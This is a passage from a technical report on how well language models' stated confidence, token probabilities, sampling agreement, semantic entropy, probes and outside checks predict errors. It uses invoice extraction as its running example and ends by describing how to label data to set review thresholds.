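| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 0.792 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.1% | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.3% | 0.708 |
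| Gemma 3 27B | 78.5% | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 0.498 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its ratings are. Five of the models in the table got between 94% and 95% right, but their AUROCs range from 0.708 to 0.806. GPT-5.4 reached 0.649, well below the 0.793 of GPT-oss-20B, a much smaller model from the same company.

AUROC can rise from one version to the next because the new model gives its mistakes lower ratings or because it corrects the old model's confident errors. Cacioli separates these causes by following the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Claude Opus 4.1 had 80 such questions. Opus 4.5 still got most of them wrong, but its average rating on those fell from 89 to 81. Gemma 3 27B had 321 such questions. Gemma 4 31B answered 83% of them correctly and barely lowered its ratings on the rest. When it got a question wrong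 that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, its average rating was 91. A firm that upgrades from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would see far fewer errors, but the remaining ones would still have high ratings.

The subject also matters. Cacioli sorted the questions into six groups, and the ratings predicted correct answers best in applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (average AUROC 0.750) and worst in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). The models were least accurate on the professional questions, so easier questions can't explain the difference. Cacioli suggests, but didn't test, that professional questions often depend on specific facts that a model either has or hasn't learned, while reasoning can go wrong through a series of plausible steps.

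The differences between subjects hold for the 33 models as a group but not for any one of them. When Cacioli split a model's questions into random halves, the model's strong and weak subjects in one half hardly predicted those in the other. A typical combination of model and subject contained only 20 errors. So a supplier can't use the atlas to look up how good a particular model's ratings are on law questions.

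Filling in missing ratings with a default value can distort such a test, as a correction in the atlas shows. GPT-oss-120B left out the confidence in 980 of its 1,500 responses, and Cacioli's software filled in 50 each time. The first version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model and described it as a distinct kind of failure. Among the 518 responses with a real rating, the AUROC was 0.800. UiPath makes the same kind of mistake when it gives a confidence of 1.0 for models that don't return token probabilities.

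ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured calibration, which the atlas doesn't, on their 200 private questions. They found that the most accurate of their 15 models wasn't the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than the paper's baseline for calibrated random guessing. Two of the 15 did better than the human who took the same test. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

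### Seven small models that all failed

The worst recent result for stated confidence is in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Seven models answered 524 trivia questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They got between 59% and 76% right, but on average 92% of their ratings were 95 or higher. Two models never gave a rating below 50. Cacioli classified the ratings of all seven as "Invalid".

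The seven models in these trivia results had 3 to 9 billion parameters and ran on a single consumer graphics card, although Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls them frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. The paper says their ratings all turned out to be invalid. That finding is important for firms that run small models on their own computers, but it isn't evidence about the large commercial models behind most products.

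The verdict also depends on Cacioli's own scale, which he adapted from clinical personality tests that include checks for people who give the same answer to everything. In the trivia study, a rating of 50 or more counted as high. A model failed if more than 95% of its ratings fell on the same side of 50, or if it gave high ratings to nearly all of its wrong answers.

This rule can reject a useful score. It would reject the 95/90 score from the earlier invoice example, even though that score ranked the totals perfectly. The seven models did much worse than that, but not all were at chance. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

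*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected account of the scale, shows that whether a model passes depends heavily on the cut-off between high and low confidence. Of the 33 models in the atlas, 24 fail when the cut-off is 50, but 28 or 29 pass when it is between 90 and 95. The median model gave a rating of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so any useful differences are concentrated at the top of the scale.

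Passing alone is weak evidence that a model's ratings predict correct answers. Gemma 3 12B passes with a boundary of 95 although its AUROC is 0.505, which is about chance. Cacioli withdrew the earlier validation of the scale that the trivia study relied on, and he has not tested the revised rules on new data.

In the trivia study's second test, the models rated their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt that Cacioli prints asked them to rate "the answer above" without first asking for an answer, so many probably returned a phrase instead of answering the question. This makes the result weak evidence against ratings in words.

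### The same model, asked differently

In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli also reports a simpler rating. Twenty models answered 452 two-option questions and had to either keep or withdraw each answer. For 15 of the models, this choice was measurably related to whether the answer was right. Those 15 withdrew between 10% and 60% of their wrong answers.

Across 20 models, how well a model's 0-to-100 confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones was unrelated to how well its choices to keep or withdraw answers did. DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors but withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which would make its choices useless for deciding what a person should check. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers. Yet both models' ratings separated right from wrong fairly well on MMLU, with AUROCs of 0.769 and 0.765. Three small Gemma 3 models did better with the keep-or-withdraw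 choice than with the ratings.

Both the questions and the format differed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the change. In another example, Gemma 3 27B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 in trivia experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, who used ten phrases in a separate prompt, and 0.565 on MMLU, where the ratings were numbers.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Cacioli reanalysed ratings that Daniel Yang, Tsai and Yamada collected in 2024 from 11 models on ten sets of questions, using 17 ways of asking. With a boundary of 90, between 19% and 60% of the combinations of model and question set failed his check, depending on how the researchers asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that calibration and discrimination vary across tasks, subjects and models.

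### Agents that rate their own work

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in many steps, often with tools such as web search. Its final confidence rating has to account for everything that could have gone wrong at each step.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents built on models from six companies, with both clean and buried evidence. Most ratings were between 90 and 100. In that range, ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

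Models from the same two companies can differ this much on identical tasks, so "language models are overconfident" is too broad a claim. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which covers reasoning and agent tasks, gives similar evidence for four other models. The table shows the range of results for these four models' stated confidence across three comparisons.

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
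| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.694 to 0.774 | 0.231 to 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.587 to 0.882 | 0.109 to 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.736 to 0.827 | 0.152 to 0.196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.789 to 0.895 | 0.036 to 0.055 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well calibrated in every comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash had about half the calibration error of its predecessor, but in one comparison its AUROC was 0.587, down from the older model's 0.694. Its calibration error (ECE) was lowest in that same comparison, at 0.109, so a supplier who tracked only calibration would have missed the drop in AUROC.

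It is easier to mistake progress for success on harder tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) examined 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. A frontier model stated the probability that it could solve each one.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60 to 69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70 to 79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
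| 80 to 89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90 to 99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated confidence averaged 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while stating 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093. The model had repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of one problem to another as a full proof.

The same ratings were useful for ranking the problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the 26 problems rated at 70% or more included six of the nine that the model solved. A random 26 would have included about three. Nine solved problems are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

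An agent that reports whether it has finished an office task is in a similar position. An expense claim filed without one receipt looks much like a complete one from the conversation alone. A mathematician can check a proof, and a question-answering test has an answer key, but an office task may have no agreed definition of "finished", so the conjectures and the tests are only indirect evidence about such tasks.

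### Invoices, medicine and law

The two tests by Kumar and by Jin and colleagues are the most direct evidence for the clerk's invoices. Their AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 are close to the average for the 33 models on MMLU, so stated confidence seems to work about as well on invoices as on exam questions. It is reliable enough to put doubtful fields near the top of a list, but not to approve the others without a check.

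The invoice tests are small. Even if Kumar's 267 fields were independent, the AUROC for GPT-4o would have a margin of error of nearly 0.07 either way. The true margin is probably wider, because fields from the same invoice share a scan and layout. The slightly higher values for the newer models may therefore not be real improvements.

The atlas's results for medicine and law are encouraging, but they may not carry over to real cases. In 2023, every method performed poorly on professional knowledge, while in 2026 stated confidence worked best on professional subjects. But these were multiple-choice questions, each with all the necessary facts and one correct option. In practice, a patient may leave out a crucial symptom, and the answer to a question about a tenancy may depend on the country. A model that answers textbook questions well can still give a high rating to a wrong answer about a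 particular case.

The exam results are a reasonable starting point for a product that answers factual questions about tax rules or drug doses, but much weaker evidence for one that advises patients or one that handles complaints. Neither the atlas nor Humanity's Last Exam includes customer-service conversations, where people may not agree on which answers were correct. A supplier of either of these products would first need a written standard for a correct answer, and then experts to apply it.

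### Why users may find the ratings useful anyway

Practitioners often think more highly of these ratings than the calibration figures suggest. In the contract projects that schiiss described, coloured ratings guided checking, and Parallel's published counts support this approach.

Researchers and practitioners judge stated ratings partly by different criteria. Many users never read the percentages and only want to know which items to check first, and an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 helps with that. In Cacioli's two-option questions, dropping the less certain half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers raised its accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, but doing the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its accuracy only from 94.7% to 95.0%.

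Most models rarely give a low rating, so the few low ratings they give tend to be informative. A clerk who checks only the totals with low ratings will find many errors for little work, but will miss the errors with high ratings. On the 1,000 poor scans in the earlier example, the model rates 52 totals at 60%, and 40 of them are wrong. The clerk finds an error in about three out of four totals checked and has good reason to think the rating works well, while 360 wrong totals go through with a rating of 95%.

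## Other ways to estimate uncertainty and what each one measures

Stated confidence misses wrong answers that a model rates highly, such as the 360 wrong totals on the poor scans. Other methods use signs of error besides the model's own rating, and they differ in cost and in the access they need.

| Method | Extra model calls per answer | Access needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write this text |
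| Sampling agreement | Often 4 to 10 | Text output | How often the model repeats the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Often 4 to 10, plus comparisons by a small model | Text output | How widely the answers spread over different meanings |
| Probe | None after training | Activations and checked answers | A pattern that accompanied right answers in the training data |
| Judge model | One | A second model | Whether another model accepts the answer |
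| Outside check | None | A rule, a database or the source text | Whether the answer fits an independent fact |

### Token probability

If an interface returns token probabilities, a supplier can compute a score without calling the model again. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a ten-token answer 0.60. The usual correction averages the logarithms and converts the result back:

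$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p_t* is the probability of token *t*. The result is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.95 for both answers.

Averaging token probabilities can hide one doubtful digit. Suppose an invoice total has five tokens, four with a probability of 0.99 and one, a smudged digit, with 0.5. The length-normalised score is 0.86, which would pass a threshold of 0.85 despite the doubtful digit. For amounts and account numbers, where one wrong digit makes the whole value wrong, the lowest token probability (0.5) or the product (0.48) is a better warning.

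All these versions measure how likely the model was to write a particular text. If "4,310.00" has a probability of 0.50 and other ways of writing the same amount have a combined probability of 0.45, the score is only 0.50, although the model put 95% of its probability on that amount. A fixed output format removes much of this problem.

One-word classification labels leave a model little room to word the same answer in different ways. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's developers, gives an example in which a model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The label "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, which is a probability of 97.9%. The guide calls logprobs a "direct measure of the model's confidence". They do measure how strongly the model preferred this label to the others, but many readers would label that sentence negative.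 The 97.9% doesn't measure how often labels with that probability are right.

Dong also suggests sending an item to a person if the top two labels have similar logprobs. This misses items for which the model gives a wrong label a much higher logprob than the others.

The score is even less informative if the model reasons before it answers. The answer's token probabilities then depend on the reasoning text, as stated ratings do in the formula from Wang, Luo and colleagues. Once the reasoning contains "so the total is 4,370.00", the model only has to copy that figure, and its digits will get probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was unreliable.

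### Reading the same answer in different contexts

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer, which can change whether they look better or worse than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered questions from four datasets and stated a probability for each answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers, the stated confidence and the marking fixed, and measured the length-normalised token probability of each answer after different prompts.

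| Score for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the question alone, with "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the question alone, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence appears much better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones when token probability is measured after the bare question, but the opposite appears true when it is measured after the original prompt. Switching between the two prompts changed which signal was better in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset by AUROC, counting only statistically clear changes, and in eight by expected calibration error (ECE).

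The two ECE values, 0.309 and 0.308, are nearly equal but come from opposite errors. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, too low in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, too high in all 20.

Most of the difference came from the instruction. When the prompt asked only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, token probability already had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence. This is probably because a chatbot tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a reply that begins with just a name is improbable even if the name is right. For a bare question, token probability would then partly measure how likely the model is to reply in that style.

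For a product, the reading that favours token probability is usually the relevant one, since an interface returns the probabilities from the response that contains the answer. The comparison between Gemma's ratings and token probabilities on trivia also slightly favoured token probability. But the shift appeared in larger models too, up to 72 billion parameters, so a vendor who claims that one signal beats the other should say which prompt came before the answer. Kim and Kang found that the method for combining token probabilities and the rule for marking answers correct also sometimes changed which signal performed better.

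### Which interfaces still return token probabilities

Many of the newest commercial models don't return these numbers.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
| Claude, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
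| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, according to users |
| Models with public weights, on the firm's own computers | Yes |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token log probabilities (logprobs) unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same rule for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, whose default effort is "none", and says the original GPT-5 models return an error if a request includes logprobs. UiPath lists GPT-5.4 among the models that don't return token probabilities, so a vendor's product can lack them even where OpenAI's interface offers them.

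The documentation doesn't mention some faults. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the generated token but produced a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but not from its smaller version. Developers need those alternatives to weight a rating's possible digits by their probabilities.

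Developers who lost token probabilities with GPT-5 could go back to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but OpenAI will shut down both on 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, which should still return token probabilities when reasoning is switched off. A supplier that switches reasoning off to keep token probabilities may lose accuracy, so it should compare the number of errors under both settings before deciding.

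Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field empty. These requests don't cause an error, so software that a firm switches from OpenAI to Claude keeps running without a score, and its review rules can fail as silently as those built on Extend's old score.

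Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025. A year later, they seem to be disappearing. J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Someone replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. Other users said the feature had stopped overnight, and one said it had also stopped on 2.5 (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). Another user found no setting for it in Google's newer interface (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). These are users' reports, but UiPath also lists four models from the Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 series as lacking token probabilities.

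A supplier that bases its confidence score on token probabilities therefore depends on a feature that the model provider can withdraw. The supplier can avoid this by using a model with public weights, but it then has to run the model itself.

### Sampling agreement

Sampling works with any interface that returns text. The software sends the same request *M* times and counts how often the answer *a* comes back:

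$$\text{agreement}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$$

The bracket is 1 if run *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The software should first convert "4,310.00" and "EUR 4,310" to the same number, or it will count formatting differences as disagreement.

Ten runs give a coarse score. If the model would return a certain total in 80% of an unlimited number of runs, it will still return that total in all ten runs about 11% of the time. At 95%, it will do so about 60% of the time. A score of ten out of ten can therefore come from a very stable answer or a fairly stable one, and only more runs can distinguish them.

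Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token, so nearly every run gives the same answer and agreement is close to 1 whether the total is right or wrong. Agreement scores measured at different temperatures therefore can't be compared. Suppliers can't set the temperature on OpenAI's newer models when those models reason, and Anthropic says that its models from Claude 4.7 on don't accept any value below 1.

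Generating ten answers uses roughly ten times as many output tokens as generating one. A single request to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* can return up to 128 answers, although support varies by model, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns exactly one answer per request, so the software has to send the invoice ten times to get ten answers.

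### Semantic entropy

Agreement between answers is easy to count when the answers are amounts, but not when they are sentences. Suppose a model must output the due date of an invoice dated 3 March. "By 2 April" and "within 30 days of 3 March" mean the same thing, but a program that compares text would count them as two answers.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues built on it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect false statements that a model makes up. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, set out a version that needs only text. A small language model checks each pair of answers to see whether each one follows from the other, and the software puts such pairs in the same group. If a share *p_k* of the answers falls into group *k*,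 the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose that of ten answers, seven mean 2 April, two mean 17 March and one says that payment is due immediately. Then:

$$\begin{aligned}
H &= -(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) \\
&\approx 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80
\end{aligned}$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to about 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. If the model had worded every answer differently, comparing only the text would have given 2.30 here, even though seven of the answers had the same meaning.

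Entropy also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. With groups of seven and three, agreement on the leading answer is still 0.7, but the entropy falls to 0.61 because the other three answers share one meaning. Entropy describes the question, so it is the same whichever answer the product shows. If the clerk sees the one answer that says "immediately", the score is still 0.80. The supplier should show an answer from the largest group, or score the answer it shows by the share of answers in that answer's group.

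The score's reliability depends on how accurately the answers are grouped by meaning. Wang and Zhang warn that answers can be worded differently without contradicting each other, and that similar sentences can differ in a crucial detail. A small model that can't count 30 days from 3 March would put answers with the same meaning in separate groups, raising the entropy. If it grouped "pay 4,310" and "pay 4,130" together, it would lower the entropy and hide an error.

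Two versions of a long text, such as a contract summary, will almost never mean exactly the same thing. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods Wang and Zhang describe, instead scores each sentence of the answer by how strongly the other samples contradict it on average. With ten other samples, a 20-sentence summary needs 200 comparisons, but the reader learns which sentences to check.

### A misreading repeated in every sample

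Suppose a smudge on the scan makes the 1 in 4,310.00 look like a 7, and the model returns 4,370.00 in all ten runs. Agreement is 10 out of 10. All the answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. These are the best possible scores on both measures, even though the total is wrong.

More samples won't help, because sampling varies the choice of tokens but doesn't change the smudge. Repeated sampling finds answers that the model produces inconsistently, but a model can be consistent either because it is right or because something misleads it in the same way each time. The prompt can also mislead it. If the prompt says "total" and the model takes this to mean the amount before tax, it can return that amount every time.

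Some methods therefore change the input as well. SPUQ, for example, rewords the prompt, varies the temperature and gives more weight to answers whose prompts stayed closest to the original. Box lists similar variations for its own scores. Rewording can expose an ambiguous instruction, since a clearer version may lead the model to a different amount. But it can't restore a smudged digit, which would require a change in how the image is captured or read, such as a second scan or different text-recognition software.

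### Turning the samples into a multiple-choice question

A method from June 2026 adds a step after the grouping. The software shows the same model one answer from each group as a lettered option and reads the probability of each letter. For the due date, the options would be A for 2 April, B for 17 March and C for immediately. If the probability of A is 0.9, the score for 2 April is 0.9.

This avoids the wording problem because the model chooses between letters, and each meaning has only one letter. It also makes the model compare the candidates, which neither plain sampling nor a single rating does. The method's developers report that it beat their baselines across several models and datasets, and that two additional samples were enough for competitive results. With so few samples, it would take far less computation than ten runs.

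This method needs token probabilities, so it won't work with GPT-6 Astra or with Claude through the compatible interface. It also can't select an answer that none of the samples contained. In the smudge example, 4,370.00 would be the only option. Adding "none of the above" would let the model reject that answer, but a model that misread the digit ten times would probably not do so.

### Probes

A probe uses a model's activations directly. The team collects answers that somebody has checked, saves the activations *h* at a fixed position for each one, such as the end of the answer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this formula predicts which answers are right:

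$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Once the probe is trained, the score takes almost no extra computation, because the network produces the activations anyway. But the team has to run the model itself, and it has to train a new probe whenever it changes the model.

The probe is trained on known outcomes, unlike the other signals from inside the model, so its score may be close to an uncertainty estimate from the start on documents like the training ones. But it measures whatever happened to accompany right answers in those documents. If most errors in the training set came from one supplier's handwritten invoices, the probe may have learned to recognise handwriting, and would then miss errors on printed invoices.

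Results so far depend heavily on the task, as the probes trained on Qwen and Gemma showed. A probe can also detect only information that the activations contain. If the network encoded a clear 7, its later layers may contain no sign that the total is doubtful.

### A second model as judge or surrogate

A supplier can send the invoice and the extracted total to a second model and ask whether the total is right. This requires one more call, with the document included. The reply is generated text, like a stated confidence, so its error rate needs checking just as much. It measures whether the second model marks the total as correct.

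Kim and Kang asked models to rate answers without telling them who had written each one. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was biased towards wrong answers that the model itself had given. The models were small and had no source document, so a strong model that can see the invoice should do better. But the result is still a reason not to show the judge the value it has to check.

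The alternative is to have the second model extract the total independently and let the software compare the two values. Suppose the first model gets 50 of 1,000 totals wrong and the second repeats 30 of those errors because of problems in the scans. The comparison catches 20 errors and misses 30. Its usefulness depends more on whether the second model fails on different invoices than on how accurate that model is. Two versions of the same company's model will probably share more errors than models from two companies, but a supplier would have to confirm this on its own documents.

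Many commercial interfaces no longer provide token probabilities. A product team can instead get them from a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. The team gives the surrogate the closed model's answer and reads the probability it assigns to each token. These probabilities measure how likely the surrogate would have been to write the answer, and the surrogate may encode less knowledge than the closed model.

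The team should ask the surrogate for the same output format that the first model had to use, because the surrogate's score could partly reflect whether the text matches the style its prompt calls for. Kim and Kang compared two sets of answers that one model had given to the same questions under different prompts. When they scored the answers after the prompt that had produced one of the sets, that set scored 0.187 higher on average than the other. When they scored the answers after the question alone, the two sets scored almost the same.

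### Checks outside the model

Software can often check an invoice's total quickly by adding other amounts on the invoice. If the net amount is 3,621.85 and the tax is 688.15, the total should be 4,310.00. A misread total of 4,370.00 fails this check even though ten samples agreed on it.

A database lookup compares the invoice with records, such as the purchase order or the supplier's registered bank account. Source matching checks that the extracted value appears in the document's text. The UiPath user who gave up on confidence scores used a simpler check of the same kind, testing a value's length and opening characters.

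Each of these catches different errors.

| Error | Ten samples | Adding net and tax | Matching the source text | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smudge turns 4,310.00 into 4,370.00 | Agree | Fails | Passes if text recognition made the same mistake | Fails |
| The model returns the net amount as the total | May agree | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The model invents a total for a document without one | May disagree | Can't run | Fails | Can't run if there is no order |
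| The supplier sends the same invoice twice | Agree | Passes | Passes | Fails only if the software tracks earlier payments |

A check can fail even when the model made no mistake, because the supplier may have added the amounts wrongly or delivered only part of the order. A clerk would want to see both cases anyway.

An addition check can also pass when the numbers are wrong. Sensible describes a model that added two subtotals and reported a total the document didn't state. If a model misreads the net amount and calculates the total from it, the net amount and tax still add up to that total, but only the tax is correct. The check works only if the model copied each number from the page, so it also needs source matching.

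These checks measure whether an answer fits a rule or a record. They can't give a percentage until someone counts how many of the values that pass are wrong, and they don't work when a model summarises a complaint or gives an opinion on a contract. Where a rule exists, a supplier should check against it before paying for extra samples, because the check needs no model calls and its errors have different causes from the model's.

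### What the comparisons found

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, on four models and four sets of questions. The methods included stated ratings, sampling, checks of the model's explanations, discussions between several models, and hybrids. No method was consistently best.

On open questions, methods did well more often if they compared several candidate answers, averaged stated ratings over several runs or combined different signals. On multiple-choice questions, methods that used the list of options did well more often. One of these has the model write an argument for every option before it assigns probabilities, so that it doesn't settle on one answer too early.

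Asking for more than one guess also helped in the studies by Tian and colleagues and by Merdjanovska and colleagues, which is consistent with the success of candidate answers. Another variant in Wang and Zhang's survey has the model divide 100% between its candidates and "None of the above". In their example, Paris gets 62%, London 18%, Berlin 5% and "None of the above" 15%.

Finding an invoice total is between an open question and a multiple-choice one, because the right answer is nearly always among the amounts printed on the page. A supplier could list those amounts and ask the model to divide 100% between them. The evaluation used general questions rather than documents, so this method is untested on invoices, but it needs only one call to the model.

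Direct comparisons don't consistently favor stated confidence or sampling agreement either. Ghosh and colleagues reached opposite conclusions when they used calibration error and when they used resolution. Merdjanovska and colleagues reached different conclusions about sampling agreement depending on how they drew a curve. Since the ranking depends on the model, the questions, the prompt and the measure, a supplier can't rely much on a published ranking to choose a method.

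### Combining signals

Developers have to compare the scores from these methods with known outcomes before using them to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong. A token probability of 0.95, an agreement score of 0.95 and a judge's rating of 95% can correspond to three different error rates.

Combining signals that carry different information can work better than using them separately. The broadest evidence for this comes from Wang and Zhang's evaluation, where hybrid methods did well under most conditions. There is also some evidence from the experiments where models could decline to answer. Ratings and token probabilities each improved predictions of which questions a model would decline, though this doesn't show that they improve predictions of which questions it would get wrong.

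The simplest way to combine stated ratings is to average them over several runs. If a model rates its reading of a total at 95% in six runs and 60% in four, the average is 81%, which it might never write in a single response. Averaging spreads out ratings that cluster on a few numbers, but if the model misreads the total and rates it 95% every time, the average is still 95%.

With checked examples, a team can fit the weights instead of guessing them. For signals *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, a common form is:

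$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \cdots)}}$$

One signal might be how often sampled answers agree, and another might be 1 if net and tax add up to the total and 0 if they don't. The fit gives a weight near zero to a signal that adds nothing to the others, so the team can stop computing it.

Combining two signals helps more when they find different errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoice totals are wrong, disagreement between samples flags 60 of these errors, and the addition check flags 50. If the two signals flag errors independently, together they catch 80. If every error that fails the addition check also produces disagreement, they catch only 60, and the check adds only false alarms. The overlap may be small when smudged digits cause most of the errors, because the samples agree on the misread total but the addition check fails.

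## Testing a score on labelled data and setting a threshold

To turn an agreement score or a written rating such as "high" into an uncertainty estimate, a team first defines what counts as an error, then draws a representative sample of answers and labels them without seeing the scores. It can then use the labels to tabulate accuracy for each rating, measure how well the score separates correct answers from errors, and set the review threshold based on costs.

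A team should define what counts as an error before it sees the results, because afterwards it can easily choose the definition that makes them look best. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that a firm must fix its tolerances and acceptance limits before it examines any results, though the paper is theoretical and includes no tests.

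The main example in this section is invented. A model extracts the totals of 1,000 invoices and rates its confidence "high" for 800 of its answers, "medium" for 150 and "low" for 50.

### What counts as an error

If an invoice says "1.250,00 EUR" and the model returns 1250.00, most firms would call the answer correct. In other cases, the firm has to decide what counts as correct. A payment notice may list a gross amount and a net amount after deductions. If the firm wanted the gross amount, a model that returns the net amount is wrong, even if it copied every digit correctly. On one of Lonkar's sample bank statements, a payroll payment is a negative amount, so an answer without the minus sign is wrong.

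The firm also has to decide how to count "not found". Lonkar recommends separate labels for values that are illegible, absent, ambiguous or not applicable. Without them, one labeller may mark "not found" on an unreadable invoice as correct and another as an error.

Fields whose errors have very different consequences need separate tables. A misspelled street name may do no harm, while a wrong account number can send a payment to a stranger. If the firm counts both in one error rate, that rate may be higher or lower than the rate for account numbers alone, depending on how often street names are wrong.

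People can disagree even about whether a short answer is correct. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) had two people judge 200 answers to factual questions, and the two agreed on 93%. Labellers who disagree on 7% of cases can't show that an error rate is below 4% until they settle the disagreements, for example by having a third person decide. Labellers should disagree less about invoice totals than about summaries or advice.

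### Drawing the sample and labelling it

The sample should look like the documents the threshold will apply to, so a random draw from recent live invoices is better than a folder of clean PDFs saved for demonstrations.

A large count can also be misleading if the cases aren't independent. Lonkar gives invoices from one supplier and pages from one document as examples. Suppose a team tests 800 fields, ten from each of 80 invoices. One bad scan can spoil several fields, so this sample contains less information than 800 fields from separate invoices. If the correlation between errors on the same invoice is 0.2, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. At 90% accuracy, this widens the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to 3.5.

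A random sample of 1,000 contains only 50 totals rated "low". If the team wants more, it can label extra ones, as long as it weights each rating by its share of live documents when it calculates overall accuracy.

Labellers shouldn't see the scores. Someone who sees "high" beside 4,370.00 may look less carefully at a smudged digit and mark the total as correct. It is safest to hide the model's answer too. The labeller then enters the total from the original invoice, and software compares it with the model's answer. The firm can reuse the labellers' totals when it changes the model, because the correct total for each invoice stays the same.

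### Accuracy by rating and discrimination

In the invented example, the labellers find 150 errors.

| Rating | Totals | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
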